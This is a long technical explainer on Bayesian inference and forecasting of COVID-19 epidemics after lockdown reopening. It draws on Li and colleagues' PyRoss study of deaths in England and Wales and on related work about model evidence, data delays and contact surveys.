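Given a likelihood, the modeller can draw parameters from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The algorithm starts from one set of values and proposes a small random change. It always accepts a change that raises prior times likelihood, and it accepts a change that halves this product half the time. In the long run, it visits each region of values in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Each step only compares two sets of values, so the modeller never has to calculate p(data), the denominator in Bayes' theorem.

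The version of PyRoss that Adhikari and colleagues described uses a faster approximation. It finds the most probable parameters, fits a Gaussian distribution around them and draws samples from it, discarding any with a negative value. This works well if the posterior is close to Gaussian, which is more likely when data are plentiful.

Each draw has to be a complete set of parameters, because an error in one parameter can offset an error in another. Li and colleagues found that they could fit the same deaths by assuming more people were already immune and raising β to compensate. The two explanations can lead to different forecasts. Suppose R is 0.8 in lockdown, either because everyone is susceptible or because a fifth of people are immune and β is a quarter higher. If reopening doubles contacts, R starts at 1.6 in both cases. But infections stop growing after 37.5 per cent of the population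 has caught the disease in the first case, and after a further 30 per cent has caught it in the second.

The modeller also needs to know how many people are infectious on the last day of the window, which has to be inferred from deaths. A single set of parameters gives an average number, but the actual number may differ by chance. Li and colleagues estimated it with a conditional nowcast, which draws the hidden numbers from their distribution given the observed data.

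In the Gaussian approximation, updating the forecast with observed data takes little extra computation. Suppose the model predicts 10,000 infectious people with a standard deviation of 1,000, and 100 deaths with a standard deviation of 20, and the correlation between the two is 0.6. If 120 people die, one standard deviation more than predicted, the estimate of infectious people rises by 0.6 standard deviations to 10,600, and its standard deviation falls to 800. Simulating epidemics and keeping only those that matched the data would give the same kind of answer, but hardly any simulations would match every count.

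### Simulating the reopening

The modeller now changes the contact matrix and runs the epidemic forward. PyRoss can do this exactly with the Gillespie algorithm, which simulates one event at a time. It adds up the rates of all possible events, such as an infection in one age group or a recovery in another, and draws a random waiting time with a mean of one divided by the total. It then picks an event with probability proportional to its rate. This is very slow for large populations, so PyRoss can instead use tau-leaping, which takes short time steps and draws the number of events of each type in each step from a Poisson distribution.

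Li and colleagues combined these calculations in several ways:

| Calculation | Period | Uncertainty in parameters | Chance in transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic nowcast | Inference window | Yes | No |
| Conditional nowcast | Inference window | Yes | Yes, given the observed data |
| Deterministic forecast | After the window | Yes | No |
| Stochastic forecast | After the window | Yes | Yes, starting from a conditional nowcast |

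A deterministic forecast extends the fitted average curve, which may not pass through the latest data. A stochastic forecast starts from a state consistent with the latest data, so it is the natural choice for the weeks just after a reopening.

### Where the spread comes from

A hypothetical region has 5,000 new infections a week, and 2 per cent of them lead to hospital admission. Each infection causes others exactly a week later, and R after the reopening is about 1.2. After four weeks, expected admissions are 207 a week. The table gives the standard deviation that each source of uncertainty adds, as an approximate percentage of expected admissions, for this region and for a town with 50 infections a week.

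| Source of spread | Region | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters: R before reopening, uncertain by 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance in transmission | 2% | 23% |
| Chance in which infections become recorded admissions | 7% | 69% |
| Future contact factor, uncertain by 10% | 40% | 40% |
| All combined | 45% | 86% |

Errors in R and in the contact factor compound over four generations of infection, so a 10 per cent error becomes about 40 per cent. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest dominates the total. In the region, leaving out chance in transmission would make almost no difference. Li and colleagues likewise got similar results from deterministic and stochastic forecasts when they fitted deaths in England and Wales.

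The 10 per cent figure for contacts is not pessimistic. Munday and colleagues' more realistic assumptions about English schools gave multipliers for R between 1.3 and 1.9, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 per cent if that range is a 95 per cent interval. If the modeller fixes the contact factor by assumption, the region's total spread falls from 45 to 21 per cent, but the result is then a scenario projection instead of a forecast.

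In the table, reporting varies randomly around a constant rate. Changes in the rate itself are a bigger problem because they do not average out. Adhikari and colleagues proposed including testing in the model. If health workers test eligible people at random, the expected number of positive results is the number of tests multiplied by the share of eligible people who are infected. Doubling the tests then doubles the reported cases, which would look like epidemic growth in a model that leaves out testing. If testing expands in the same week that schools open, the modeller could wrongly attribute the extra cases to the schools.

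### Averaging over models

The table also takes the model as given. To include uncertainty about the choice of model, the modeller can average the forecasts of several:

    p(future | data) = Σ_m p(future | data, model m) × p(model m | data)

For each simulated future, the modeller picks a model at random with probability p(model m | data), then draws parameters from that model's posterior. If all the models are equally probable before seeing the data, these probabilities are proportional to the model evidence. The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior, which is p(data) in Bayes' theorem.

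In the earlier example of 110 hospital admissions, R could be 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2. Adding up the column of prior times likelihood gives an evidence of 0.018. A rival model in which R is always 1.2 has an evidence of 0.025. The flexible model also allows an R of 1.2, but its evidence is lower because it spreads some of its prior over values that fit worse. The evidence therefore penalises unused flexibility, which helps to prevent overfitting. The rival gets a weight of 58 per cent, and the mean forecast for eight weeks ahead rises from 235 admissions to 373.

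One week's count has therefore moved the forecast by more than half, so such weights need care. They can also become extreme, since a difference of 8 in the logarithm of the evidence gives the better model a weight of 99.97 per cent. Li and colleagues found a difference of that size between two models of the same deaths and considered it mild, given how crude the weaker model's assumptions were.

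Model averaging includes only the listed models and weights them by how well they explain the past. If two models agree until the last day of the window and differ only in their assumed contacts after the reopening, they have exactly the same evidence, so their relative weights have to be based on something other than the data.

### Testing the method on simulated data

Li and colleagues tested their method on an epidemic they simulated with an SEIR model, which had one age group and an added compartment for deaths. People had 20 contacts a day, each contact with an infectious person had a 3.5 per cent chance of transmission, and people stayed infectious for four days on average, so R was 2.8 at the start. Two per cent of infected people died.

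The inference window began once 0.2 per cent of the population had died, so at least about a tenth had already been infected. The team used only daily deaths to estimate β and the numbers of susceptible, exposed and infectious people at the start of the window. They fixed the contact rate and the rates of progression at their true values. The prior for β was centred 20 per cent below the true value, with a standard deviation of half its mean.

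In a population of one million, Li and colleagues fitted the model to windows of 4 to 20 days and simulated 40 futures from each. As the window grew, the posterior for β narrowed and the futures moved closer together. The simulated truth stayed within the range of the futures for every window. They treated that range as a rough 97.5 per cent interval, which is slightly too high because the range of 40 independent draws contains the next draw about 95 per cent of the time.

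They also tried populations as small as 10,000, in which daily deaths were mostly in single digits and the Gaussian approximation should be less accurate. Across 16 simulated epidemics, the estimates of β were close to the true value on average, with wide intervals. But they had centred the prior on the true value for this test, which made an accurate average easier to get.

These results show that the software works and that the approximation holds in this example. They give little evidence of how often the intervals contain the true values, because the windows in the main test all came from one simulated epidemic. Wieland and colleagues tested parameter intervals on more data sets, 12 for each of two models. With the particle filter, their 95 per cent intervals contained the true parameters 92 per cent of the time for a two-variant SEIR model and 83 per cent of the time for an SIR model.

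A more basic limitation is that the fitted model had the same structure as the one that produced the data. When the model is right, the posterior should in theory concentrate around the true parameters as data accumulate. Bronstein, Engblom and Marin (2022), in *Bayesian inference in Epidemics*, called this theory a poor match for real epidemics, where data are often scarce over the period when the parameters stay constant. If the model is wrong, more data can narrow the posterior around the wrong values.

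As in the earlier CovidSim test, contacts never changed, so this test involved no reopening. Suppose the modeller in the invented region knows that R is 0.8 in lockdown and assumes that contacts will stay the same. The forecast for four weeks ahead is then 41 admissions a week. If the government reopens and R rises to 1.2, the region will have about 207 a week. The forecast would be wrong even if the modeller knew everything about the epidemic up to that day.

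Checking models against real data can expose some wrong ones before the reopening. King and colleagues fitted a stochastic SEIR model to Ebola cases in West Africa, then simulated 500 outbreaks from it. The simulations followed the overall trend, but in Guinea and Liberia the real counts were smoother from week to week than in almost all the simulations. This was a good reason to distrust the model's forecasts there, but a model that passed the same check could still fail to predict the effect of new rules.

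Li and colleagues acknowledged that a real epidemic has no "true model" to recover, and argued that modellers should judge the method by how consistently it fits and forecasts observed data. For a reopening, those data have to include a period when contacts changed.

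## England and Wales in spring 2020: forecasting from deaths by age

Li and colleagues applied their method to the first wave of COVID-19 in England and Wales. They fitted an age-structured model to seven weeks of deaths, from 6 March to 24 April 2020, and compared its forecasts with deaths over the next three weeks, up to 15 May. The government imposed a lockdown on 23 March, so the data cover the rise in deaths, the peak and part of the decline. Primary schools did not begin to reopen until 1 June, so any easing during the study was mostly people becoming more active under lockdown. The comparison therefore did not test the forecasts against a large change in the rules.

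The death data came from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which counts every death for which the certificate mentions COVID-19. Doctors could mention it based on symptoms, without a positive test. ONS's *Deaths registered weekly in England and Wales, provisional* (2020) gives 41,220 such deaths registered by 15 May, of which 11,650, or 28 per cent, occurred in care homes.

Li and colleagues left out care-home deaths because residents mostly meet people inside their own home, which conflicts with the model's assumption that people of the same age mix at random. They also assumed that everyone who died in a care home was at least 75, and that residents infected hardly anyone outside. Leaving these deaths out makes the model more coherent but the forecast less complete, since care homes accounted for 44 per cent of newly registered COVID-19 deaths in the last week of the study.

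### The model and its priors

The model has 16 age groups: five-year bands up to age 74, and one group for people aged 75 and over. Each has eight disease stages, which makes 128 compartments. After catching the infection, people are first exposed, then infectious without symptoms, then in a second infectious stage. Those with no symptoms or very mild ones recover after that stage. The others go through two later stages of illness, in which they are much less infectious, and then recover or die.

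Contacts between age groups i and j are a_i C_ij a_j, with one activity factor for each age group and no separate settings. During the lockdown, each factor falls in a straight line from 1 to a lower value, a_i^F. In one version of the model it then stays there. In the other it rises in a straight line, and by 15 May it reaches:

    a_i = a_i^F + r × (1 − a_i^F)

The easing parameter r is the share of the activity lost in lockdown that has returned by the end of the period. This differs from the share of lost contacts that has returned, because contacts depend on the activity of both people. Every age group recovers the same share, so this model cannot represent a reopening that mainly affects children or office workers.

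The version with constant contacts has 46 unknown parameters, and r is the 47th. Li and colleagues gave them these priors:

| Unknown | Parameters | Prior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of leaving the five infected stages, shown as average times | 5 | 3, 2.5, 3, 7.25 and 7.25 days | 10% of mean |
| Susceptibility, β_i | 16 | 0.04 under age 15, rising to 0.2 from age 50 | 50% of mean |
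| Infectiousness in the two later stages | 1 | 0.1 of the early level | 50% of mean |
| Midpoint and length of the fall in activity | 2 | 23 March; 12 days | 1 day each |
| Activity in lockdown, a_i^F | 16 | 0.2 | 50% of mean |
| Infections at the start, with extra detail for ages 75 and over | 6 | About 1 person in 1,000 already infected | 50% of mean |
| Easing parameter, r | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The original table gives standard deviations and bounds as multiples of the mean. For r, it lists a standard deviation of 0.1 and bounds of 0.05 and 0.5. If these were multiples, r could be at most 0.1, half its own mean, so the bounds must be absolute values. The standard deviation is almost certainly absolute too, because the appendix gives it as half the mean, which is also 0.1. However, the distribution of r is lognormal in the appendix but normal in the table. The version published in *Royal Society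 Open Science* has the same inconsistencies.

Values of r within one standard deviation (0.1) of the prior mean can produce either a shrinking epidemic or a quickly growing one. Suppose activity in lockdown is 0.4 and R is 0.7. If r is 0.1, activity rises to 0.46 by 15 May, contacts rise by a third and R reaches 0.93. If r is 0.3, contacts more than double and R reaches 1.47.

The prior for activity in lockdown looks too low. If everyone's factor is 0.2, people have 4 per cent of their normal contacts. In the CoMix survey, English adults under 60 reported about 27 per cent of their POLYMOD contacts during the first lockdown, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.5. The prior gives a factor that high a probability of only about 1 per cent. Some of the gap is justified, because the model's factors also have to account for masks and hand washing.

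Li and colleagues also used the early data informally to set some of the priors. They scaled β so that the model roughly reproduced the early growth in cases, and chose the starting numbers of infections to agree reasonably well with the first few weeks of deaths. They then used the same data again in the likelihood, which makes the posterior somewhat too confident, though probably not by much because these priors are wide.

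Li and colleagues acknowledged that a smaller model would probably have fitted about as well, but they kept the large one to show that the method could handle it.

### What deaths could not determine

A thousand deaths could result from 10,000 infections with a fatality rate of 10 per cent, or from 20,000 infections with a rate of 5 per cent. Both produce the same curve of deaths until immunity slows the epidemic, so a modeller cannot infer from deaths alone how many people were infected or what share of them had symptoms.

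Li and colleagues took the share with symptoms and the fatality rate from Italian surveillance data from early in the pandemic, and held both fixed. For people with more than very mild symptoms, they fitted an exponential curve to the fatality rates between ages 40 and 90 and extended it to younger people:

    f = 0.000143 × e^(age/13.1)

The rate doubles about every nine years of age, from 0.3 per cent at 40 to 1.4 per cent at 60 and 6.4 per cent at 80. The team considered these figures very uncertain but held them fixed, so the spread of the forecasts includes none of that uncertainty. They named the lack of case data as the study's main limitation.

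Fixing the fatality rate also affects the estimates of susceptibility. The model inferred a higher β for people aged 75 and over than for any other group, well above what the prior suggested. Li and colleagues offered two explanations:

- The assumed fatality rate may rise too slowly with age. The model would then need too many infections among the oldest people to match their deaths, and would get them by raising β.
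- Older people's contacts may really be more likely to infect them, for medical reasons or because they spend more time in risky places such as hospitals.

Li and colleagues lacked accurate counts of infections by age, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations. If the first is correct, fewer older people were infected than the model estimated. They noted that Davies and colleagues had found a weaker rise in susceptibility with age, and concluded that both explanations probably contributed.

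Later estimates support the first explanation. The antibody-based fatality rates published in 2022 rise about twentyfold between ages 60 and 90, while the rate Li and colleagues assumed rises only tenfold. The comparison is rough because the 2022 figures are shares of all infected people, including those without symptoms. Still, if the assumed rate for the oldest group was half what it should have been relative to other ages, the model would have needed twice as many infections in that group to produce the same number of deaths.

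This error has little effect on a three-week forecast of deaths, because the extra infections and the low fatality rate cancel out. It matters more over several months, because the model would overestimate how many older people had become immune and so underestimate how many could still die after a reopening.

### Fisher information and sensitivity

To find out which parameters the deaths could constrain, Li and colleagues calculated the Fisher information matrix. It measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around the best-fitting parameters:

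    F_ab = −⟨ ∂² log L / ∂θ_a ∂θ_b ⟩
    s_a  = θ_a × √F_aa

The angle brackets denote an average over all the data the model could produce. The second line turns each diagonal entry into a sensitivity, s_a, which measures the effect of a given percentage change in one parameter.

Suppose a model predicts 1,000 deaths in a week, with a standard deviation of 32, and raising one parameter by 1 per cent increases the prediction to 1,050. This is a change of about 1.6 standard deviations, so the sensitivity is about 160. At a sensitivity of 100, a 1 per cent change in the parameter moves the prediction by one standard deviation and typically lowers the log-likelihood by half a unit.

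Five parameters had sensitivities above 100: the rates of leaving the first three infected stages, the susceptibility of people aged 75 and over, and the date of the lockdown. This makes sense because the three rates affect how quickly infections multiply, most deaths were among older people, and locking down a day later would have allowed another day of rapid growth.

A high sensitivity doesn't guarantee a precise estimate, though, because it measures the effect of changing one parameter while the others stay fixed. When several parameters change together, their effects can cancel, and the off-diagonal entries of the matrix capture this. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue is a combination of changes that barely affects the predicted deaths. Li and colleagues called such a combination a soft mode.

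One soft mode involves the two early infectious stages, which last 2.5 and 3 days on average. If the first gets shorter and the second gets longer by the same amount, the average infectious period is still 5.5 days, and the deaths hardly change. The two later stages of illness can offset each other in the same way.

The prior standard deviations of these two early stages are about 0.25 and 0.3 days. Even if the data fixed their total at exactly 5.5 days, the standard deviation for the first stage would fall only to 0.19 days. This is why most of the posteriors in the study overlapped strongly with their priors, including those of some highly sensitive parameters. The early growth rate depends on a combination of β and the rates, and it was tightly constrained even though the individual parameters were not.

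Li and colleagues saw soft modes as an argument for Bayesian methods. An estimate based only on the likelihood could end up almost anywhere along a soft mode, while a prior keeps the parameters near medically plausible values. This is a good argument if the prior comes from evidence, as it does for the length of each disease stage, but the data cannot correct a bad prior along a soft mode.

The data hardly constrain infectiousness late in the illness, so this parameter is weakly identifiable. Its posterior stayed close to the prior, with a mean of 0.1. At that value, someone who becomes properly ill causes about a fifth of their infections in the two later stages. Li and colleagues cited medical evidence suggesting that the true value might be zero, as several other models assumed. The fit could not produce zero because the lognormal prior excludes it. Li and colleagues suggested using the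 medical evidence to revise the prior.

### Three contact matrices, nearly the same forecast

Li and colleagues tried three contact matrices. Two were earlier estimates, one by Prem and colleagues and one by Fumanelli and colleagues, both based on POLYMOD. For the third, they assumed that people meet at random regardless of age, so everyone has the same number of contacts and the same mix of ages among them.

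The three matrices differ considerably. The one from Prem and colleagues has large jumps between neighbouring age groups, especially in contacts with people aged 75 and over, because POLYMOD surveyed a limited number of people. Random mixing gives older people far more contacts than the other two matrices do. All three versions still fitted the deaths and produced almost identical forecasts.

They could do so because the model estimated a separate β for each age group. Infections depend on the product β_i C_ij, so a higher β can make up for too few contacts. The estimates of β varied erratically above age 60 with the matrix from Prem and colleagues. With random mixing, β was lower for older people, which offset their extra contacts.

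For example, in the invented population from earlier, a quarter of people are young and the rest are adults. With everything open, a young person meets 18 young people and 9 adults a day, and an adult meets 3 young people and 12 adults. Once the age mix of infections has settled, the share of people who are infectious is three times as high among the young as among adults, such as 3 per cent and 1 per cent.

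Now suppose a modeller wrongly assumes random mixing, with the same average of 18 contacts. Everyone then meets 4.5 young people and 13.5 adults.

| | Young | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious people met per day, true matrix | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Infectious people met per day, random mixing | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| True β | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| β that the modeller would infer | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| Daily infection risk, both models | 1.26% | 0.42% |

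Both models give the same number of infections in each group and the same R of 2.94. The modeller would wrongly conclude that young people are three times as susceptible as adults, but would still forecast correctly as long as all contacts change by the same proportion.

Li and colleagues concluded that separating home, work and school contacts would do relatively little to improve the inference. Their results support this for the spring of 2020, when a single factor per age group was enough to describe what happened. Settings may still matter for predicting a change in just one of them, such as a school reopening, where the two invented models would give different predictions.

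### Model evidence

The compensation is only partial, because β cannot change how strongly people mix with others of their own age. Li and colleagues used the model evidence, the likelihood averaged over the prior, to test whether the data on deaths favoured one matrix over another. On a natural-log scale, the matrix from Prem and colleagues scored about 3 units higher than the one from Fumanelli and colleagues. Random mixing scored about 8 units lower.

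If the models start equally probable, a gap of 3 units favours the better one by 20 to 1. Li and colleagues considered the 8-unit gap mild, but it favours the better model by about 3,000 to 1, which clearly shows that people mix more with others of similar age.

However, their likelihood probably understates how much deaths vary by chance. If the true variance were twice as large, a gap of 8 units due to worse fit would shrink to about 4, or odds of 55 to 1. The ranking would probably stay the same, but the exact odds are unreliable.

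A model can have low evidence because it fits badly or because it needs fine-tuning. The following identity separates the two:

    log Z = ⟨log L⟩ − D_KL(posterior ‖ prior)

Z is the evidence. The first term on the right is the log-likelihood averaged over the posterior, which measures fit. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes fine-tuning by measuring how far the posterior has moved from the prior or narrowed within it.

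In the earlier example of 110 hospital admissions, the flexible model has an average log-likelihood of −3.75 and a penalty of 0.27. The alternative model, in which R is always 1.2, has an average log-likelihood of −3.70 and no penalty. The flexible model therefore has lower evidence, mainly because of the penalty for its flexibility. In the study of England and Wales, the gaps in average log-likelihood were similar to the gaps in evidence, so the matrices differed mainly in how well they fitted the data.

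The evidence is hard to compute because it is an integral over 46 or 47 parameters. Li and colleagues used thermodynamic integration, which starts from an easier distribution and moves gradually to the real posterior:

    log Z = ∫ ⟨log L − log L*⟩_z dz,     z from 0 to 1

The calculation starts from a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. L* is the likelihood for which that approximation would be exact, scaled so that its evidence is 1. As z goes from 0 to 1, the distribution changes from the Gaussian to the true posterior. At each of several values of z, the team drew samples by MCMC and averaged the difference between the two log-likelihoods. The closer the Gaussian is to the posterior, the fewer values of z are needed.

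They also compared the version with constant contacts and the version with easing. After seven weeks of data, the two had similar evidence, so deaths up to 24 April gave almost no reason to prefer either, although their predictions for the following weeks were quite different.

### The forecasts

With contacts held at their lockdown level, the forecasts predicted too few deaths in the later weeks with all three contact matrices. Li and colleagues attributed the error mainly to leaving out the easing of lockdown and thought nobody should have expected this version to be accurate. England's official medium-term projections nevertheless made a similar assumption for eight weeks ahead, according to *Real-time modelling of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic in England 2020-2023* (2024).

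When Li and colleagues added r, the forecasts became wider and predicted more deaths in later weeks, which agreed better with the data. Most of the forecasts' width came from uncertainty about the parameters.

The improvement came from the prior, because after seven weeks of data the posterior for r was still close to it. The forecast therefore mostly reflected the assumption that about a fifth of lost activity would return, give or take a tenth. That assumption also relied partly on hindsight. The team estimated r from deaths, but they chose the shape of the activity curve to mimic Google's data on time spent in shops, workplaces and other places in the UK, which already showed activity recovering. A forecaster on 24 April would have had to guess that activity would keep rising steadily for three more weeks.

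Li and colleagues then extended the inference window from seven weeks to eight, nine and ten. The fit to the full ten weeks improved, as expected when more of those weeks are used for inference. The ten-week window left nothing to forecast, so its good fit shows only that the model can match the data with reasonable parameter values.

As the window grew, the posterior for r moved towards larger values, but even at ten weeks it still depended significantly on the prior. Li and colleagues attributed this to the delay between infection and death. At the prior means, the five infected stages last 23 days in total. The table shows roughly when people who died on the last day of each window had caught the disease, and how much of the model's straight-line easing had taken place by then.

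| Window | Last day of data | Typical date of infection | Easing completed by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 24 April | 1 April | 6% |
| 8 weeks | 1 May | 8 April | 21% |
| 9 weeks | 8 May | 15 April | 36% |
| 10 weeks | 15 May | 22 April | 51% |

In the model, activity stops falling around 29 March. The seven-week window therefore contains hardly any deaths from infections during the easing, and even the ten-week window covers mostly the first half of the easing.

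The delay explains why the posterior for r stayed wide. The posteriors from nine and ten weeks of data also differed markedly. Li and colleagues said this made the forecasts less robust and might be a sign of over-fitting, in which a model fits noise as if it were a real pattern. They mainly blamed the assumption that activity rises in a straight line.

If activity recovers slowly at first and then faster, the best-fitting straight line gets steeper with each week of data. Suppose 2 per cent of lost activity returns in the first fortnight and another 8 per cent in the second. A line over the first fortnight rises by 1 percentage point a week, while a line over all four weeks rises by 2.5. The estimate of r would keep rising, and each posterior would be too narrow because it excludes the possibility that the recovery isn't linear.

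The likelihood's understated variance could also contribute to over-fitting, as could errors in the data, such as COVID-19 deaths that doctors failed to recognise early in the epidemic. Li and colleagues suggested that a fatality rate that changes over time could account for such errors.

Counting deaths by the date they were registered would also have distorted the data. Friday 8 May was a bank holiday, and ONS recorded only 88 registrations of deaths from all causes that day, compared with 2,950 the Friday before. Many of the missing deaths appeared in the following week's figures. Li and colleagues' data probably avoid this problem, because they include deaths in the week ending 6 March, which suggests that Li and colleagues counted deaths by the date they happened.

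The estimate of r may also reflect errors unrelated to easing. Most people who died by 15 May had caught the disease by late April, when the lockdown was still fully in force. Deaths would also have fallen more slowly than the constant-contacts version predicted if people took longer to die than the model assumed, or if infections spread from care homes and hospitals into the community. In a model where only r can slow the decline, either effect would look like a return of contacts. Deaths by age cannot rule this out, but contact surveys from the same weeks could have provided a check.

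The parameter r, which matters most for a reopening, changed the most as the window grew, while most of the other parameters changed little. Li and colleagues judged the forecasts reasonably accurate and robust within the period they studied, which seems fair for a three-week forecast of a declining epidemic.

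## How new data refine the forecast

Once restrictions ease, the forecaster can use the first weeks of data to update the prior for the effect on contacts, then make a new forecast and repeat the process as more data arrive. In England and Wales, the estimate of the easing parameter r rose as Li and colleagues added more weeks of death data.

### Updating the estimate week by week

Suppose a country reopens on a single day. The forecaster's prior for r, the share of lost activity that returns, is normal with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A week of data is informative if it reflects infections from after the reopening. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each informative week gives an independent estimate of r equal to 0.4, with a standard error of 0.2.

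The forecaster weights the prior and each estimate by precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior has a precision of 100 and each week adds 25, so after n weeks:

    mean of r          = (100 × 0.2 + 25n × 0.4) / (100 + 25n)
    standard deviation = 1 / √(100 + 25n)

The last two columns of the table convert r into R for the lockdown in the earlier example, where activity was 0.4 and R was 0.7.

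| Informative weeks | Mean of r | Standard deviation | R at that mean | 95% range for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 1.18 | 0.71–1.78 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.089 | 1.29 | 0.84–1.84 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.071 | 1.47 | 1.08–1.92 |
| 12 | 0.35 | 0.050 | 1.63 | 1.33–1.96 |

One week of data hardly changes the forecast. Four weeks of data carry as much weight as the prior, so the mean is then 0.30, halfway between 0.2 and 0.4. By that time the forecaster can be fairly sure that the epidemic is growing, although the size of the growth is still very uncertain. If the prior's standard deviation had been half as large, at 0.05, the mean would have taken sixteen weeks to reach 0.30.

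Real data usually refine the forecast less than this, because errors in successive weeks are related. Suppose half the variance of each weekly estimate comes from an error that is the same every week, such as a wrong assumption about how long people take to die. After twelve weeks, the mean would be only 0.26 and the standard deviation 0.083, slightly less precise than after two weeks with independent errors. Behaviour also keeps changing after a reopening, so data from the earliest weeks gradually go out of date.

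### What the delay costs

An infection enters the data only when someone tests positive, goes into hospital or dies. *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number* (Sherratt, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) used average delays for England of 5.2 days from infection to symptoms, 4.4 days from symptoms to a positive test and 14.3 days from symptoms to death. A positive test therefore reflects an infection about 10 days earlier, and a death one about 20 days earlier. Testing later became faster. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (Temfack and Wyse, 2026) assumed an average of 5 days from infection to a reported case for Ireland in 2022.

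In the invented country, the true value of r is 0.4, so R jumps to 1.79 on the day of the reopening. If each infection causes others a week later, infections double about every eight days. The table shows how far the epidemic has progressed by the end of the first informative week, when the mean of r moves from 0.20 to 0.24.

| Delay from infection to data | Estimate first moves | Daily infections, compared with reopening day | Infections since reopening that are not yet in the data |
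|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Day 12 | 2.7 times | 54% |
| 10 days | Day 17 | 4.1 times | 75% |
| 20 days | Day 27 | 9.5 times | 91% |

A forecaster who relies on deaths would not reach a mean of 0.30 until day 48. By then, infections would be 55 times as high as on the day of the reopening, unless immunity had slowed them or people had reacted. The delays also vary from person to person. In the data Sherratt and colleagues used, the time from symptoms to death had a standard deviation of 9.5 days, so the deaths in any one week come from infections both before and after a reopening, which blurs a sudden change in R.

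Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, measured how much cases grew during the delay after restrictions began. After the first national measure in the United Kingdom, on 13 March 2020, confirmed cases kept doubling about every three days for another nine days, rising about eightfold before any slowdown was visible. When restrictions are relaxed, infections can build up for several days while reported cases still fall. Pellis and colleagues recommended testing people without symptoms to shorten the delay, and leaving enough time between changes to assess each one.

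*Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates a government that automatically adjusts restrictions to the latest counts. Cutting the delay in those counts from 14 days to 2 reduced total cases by 80 per cent and slightly reduced the average level of restrictions. Real governments do not react this mechanically, but the result suggests that faster data can help more than a better model.

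### Early signals compared

Forecasters can choose between faster and slower signals, and each has its own bias.

| Signal | Delay after infection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-phone mobility | None; it tracks behaviour directly | Measures movement, so it misses masks and distancing |
| Contact surveys | None, apart from about a week to collect answers | People report their own contacts, and parents answer for children |
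| Reported cases | About 5 to 10 days | Depends on who gets tested |
| Hospital admissions | About 10 days | Mostly reflects infections in older people |
| Deaths | About 20 days | Reflects the oldest people and outbreaks in care homes |

Sherratt and colleagues estimated R separately from cases, admissions and deaths in seven English regions between March and August 2020. The three estimates often differed, although they should agree if the assumed delays after infection are right and each source catches a constant share of infections. In the North East and Yorkshire, R fell below 1 on 1 April according to admissions but on 22 April according to cases. A forecaster's choice of data could therefore shift the apparent timing of a lockdown's effect by three weeks.

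The gap mattered again as restrictions eased. Between late May and early August, the national R estimated from cases averaged 14 per cent higher than the R estimated from deaths. From late March to late August, the share of positive tests from people under 50 rose from 24 to 77 per cent. Wider testing probably explains some of this. But if younger people did begin to mix sooner, cases gave the better early warning, because deaths reflected infections in an older part of the population.

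*Estimates of regional infectivity of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom* is more reassuring, reporting that different sources gave similar values of R after the initial peak, with no sign of systematic bias in the faster ones. Sherratt and colleagues also found close agreement at the national level from mid-April until June, so the two studies are compatible for the lockdown itself. Agreement during a lockdown is a poor guide to whether the sources will agree afterwards, when both testing and the ages of infected people may change.

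Mobility data avoid the delay, but the modeller must work out how movement affects transmission. *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020) examined this link in 11 European countries. The correlation between mobility and government measures was above 0.85, yet a model that explained R by mobility alone fitted far worse than one that used the measures.

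They also estimated that lockdown lowered R by 18.3 per cent through reduced mobility, much less than lockdown's total effect. The uncertainty is unclear. They report a 95 per cent interval of 12.2 to 44.4 per cent, which excludes zero and so should imply a probability of at least 97.5 per cent that the effect is above zero, but they report a probability of 89.6 per cent. Even so, the results give good reason not to assume that transmission will recover as much as movement does.

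### Do contact surveys improve forecasts?

Contact surveys come closer to what an age-structured model needs, since they record who meets whom. Munday, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the use of social contact data to produce age-specific short-term forecasts*, tested whether the weekly CoMix survey improved forecasts in England. Their model calculates new infections in each age group from recent infections in every group:

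    I(t) = Σ_s w(s) × K(t−s) × I(t−s)

I(t) lists the infections by age in week t, K is the next-generation matrix, and w(s) is the share of transmission that occurs s weeks after infection. The team compared four versions. The first built K from CoMix, and the second built it from the pre-pandemic POLYMOD survey. The third estimated the links between age groups from the epidemic data alone, and the fourth allowed no transmission between groups.

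The researchers made forecasts on 29 dates between October 2020 and November 2021, each time fitting the model to the previous eight weeks of data and predicting up to four weeks ahead. They forecast both reported cases and infections, with infections estimated from a national household survey that tested people whether or not they felt ill.

Munday and colleagues scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the whole forecast distribution lies from the outcome. For a forecast without any uncertainty, it equals the absolute error. The table shows each score divided by that of the model with no transmission between age groups, so a value below 1 means the forecasts were better than that model's.

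| Contact data in the model | Infections, 1 week ahead | Infections, 4 weeks ahead | Cases, 1 week ahead | Cases, 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMix | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.53 | 1.01 |
| POLYMOD | 1.21 | 0.76 | 3.78 | 1.53 |

For infections, CoMix did not help at one week, but it gave the best forecasts at two, three and four weeks. Its advantage over POLYMOD shows that recent contact data are more useful than pre-pandemic data. The gains were largest among children and older adults. Young adults mostly infected each other, so contact with other age groups mattered less for them.

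The benefit disappeared for reported cases. Case counts also depend on testing rules, which changed repeatedly, and the case forecasts did not use the antibody data that informed the infection forecasts. At four weeks, assuming that cases would stay at their current level scored 0.74, better than any of the models. The same assumption scored 0.68 for infections, where only the CoMix model beat it.

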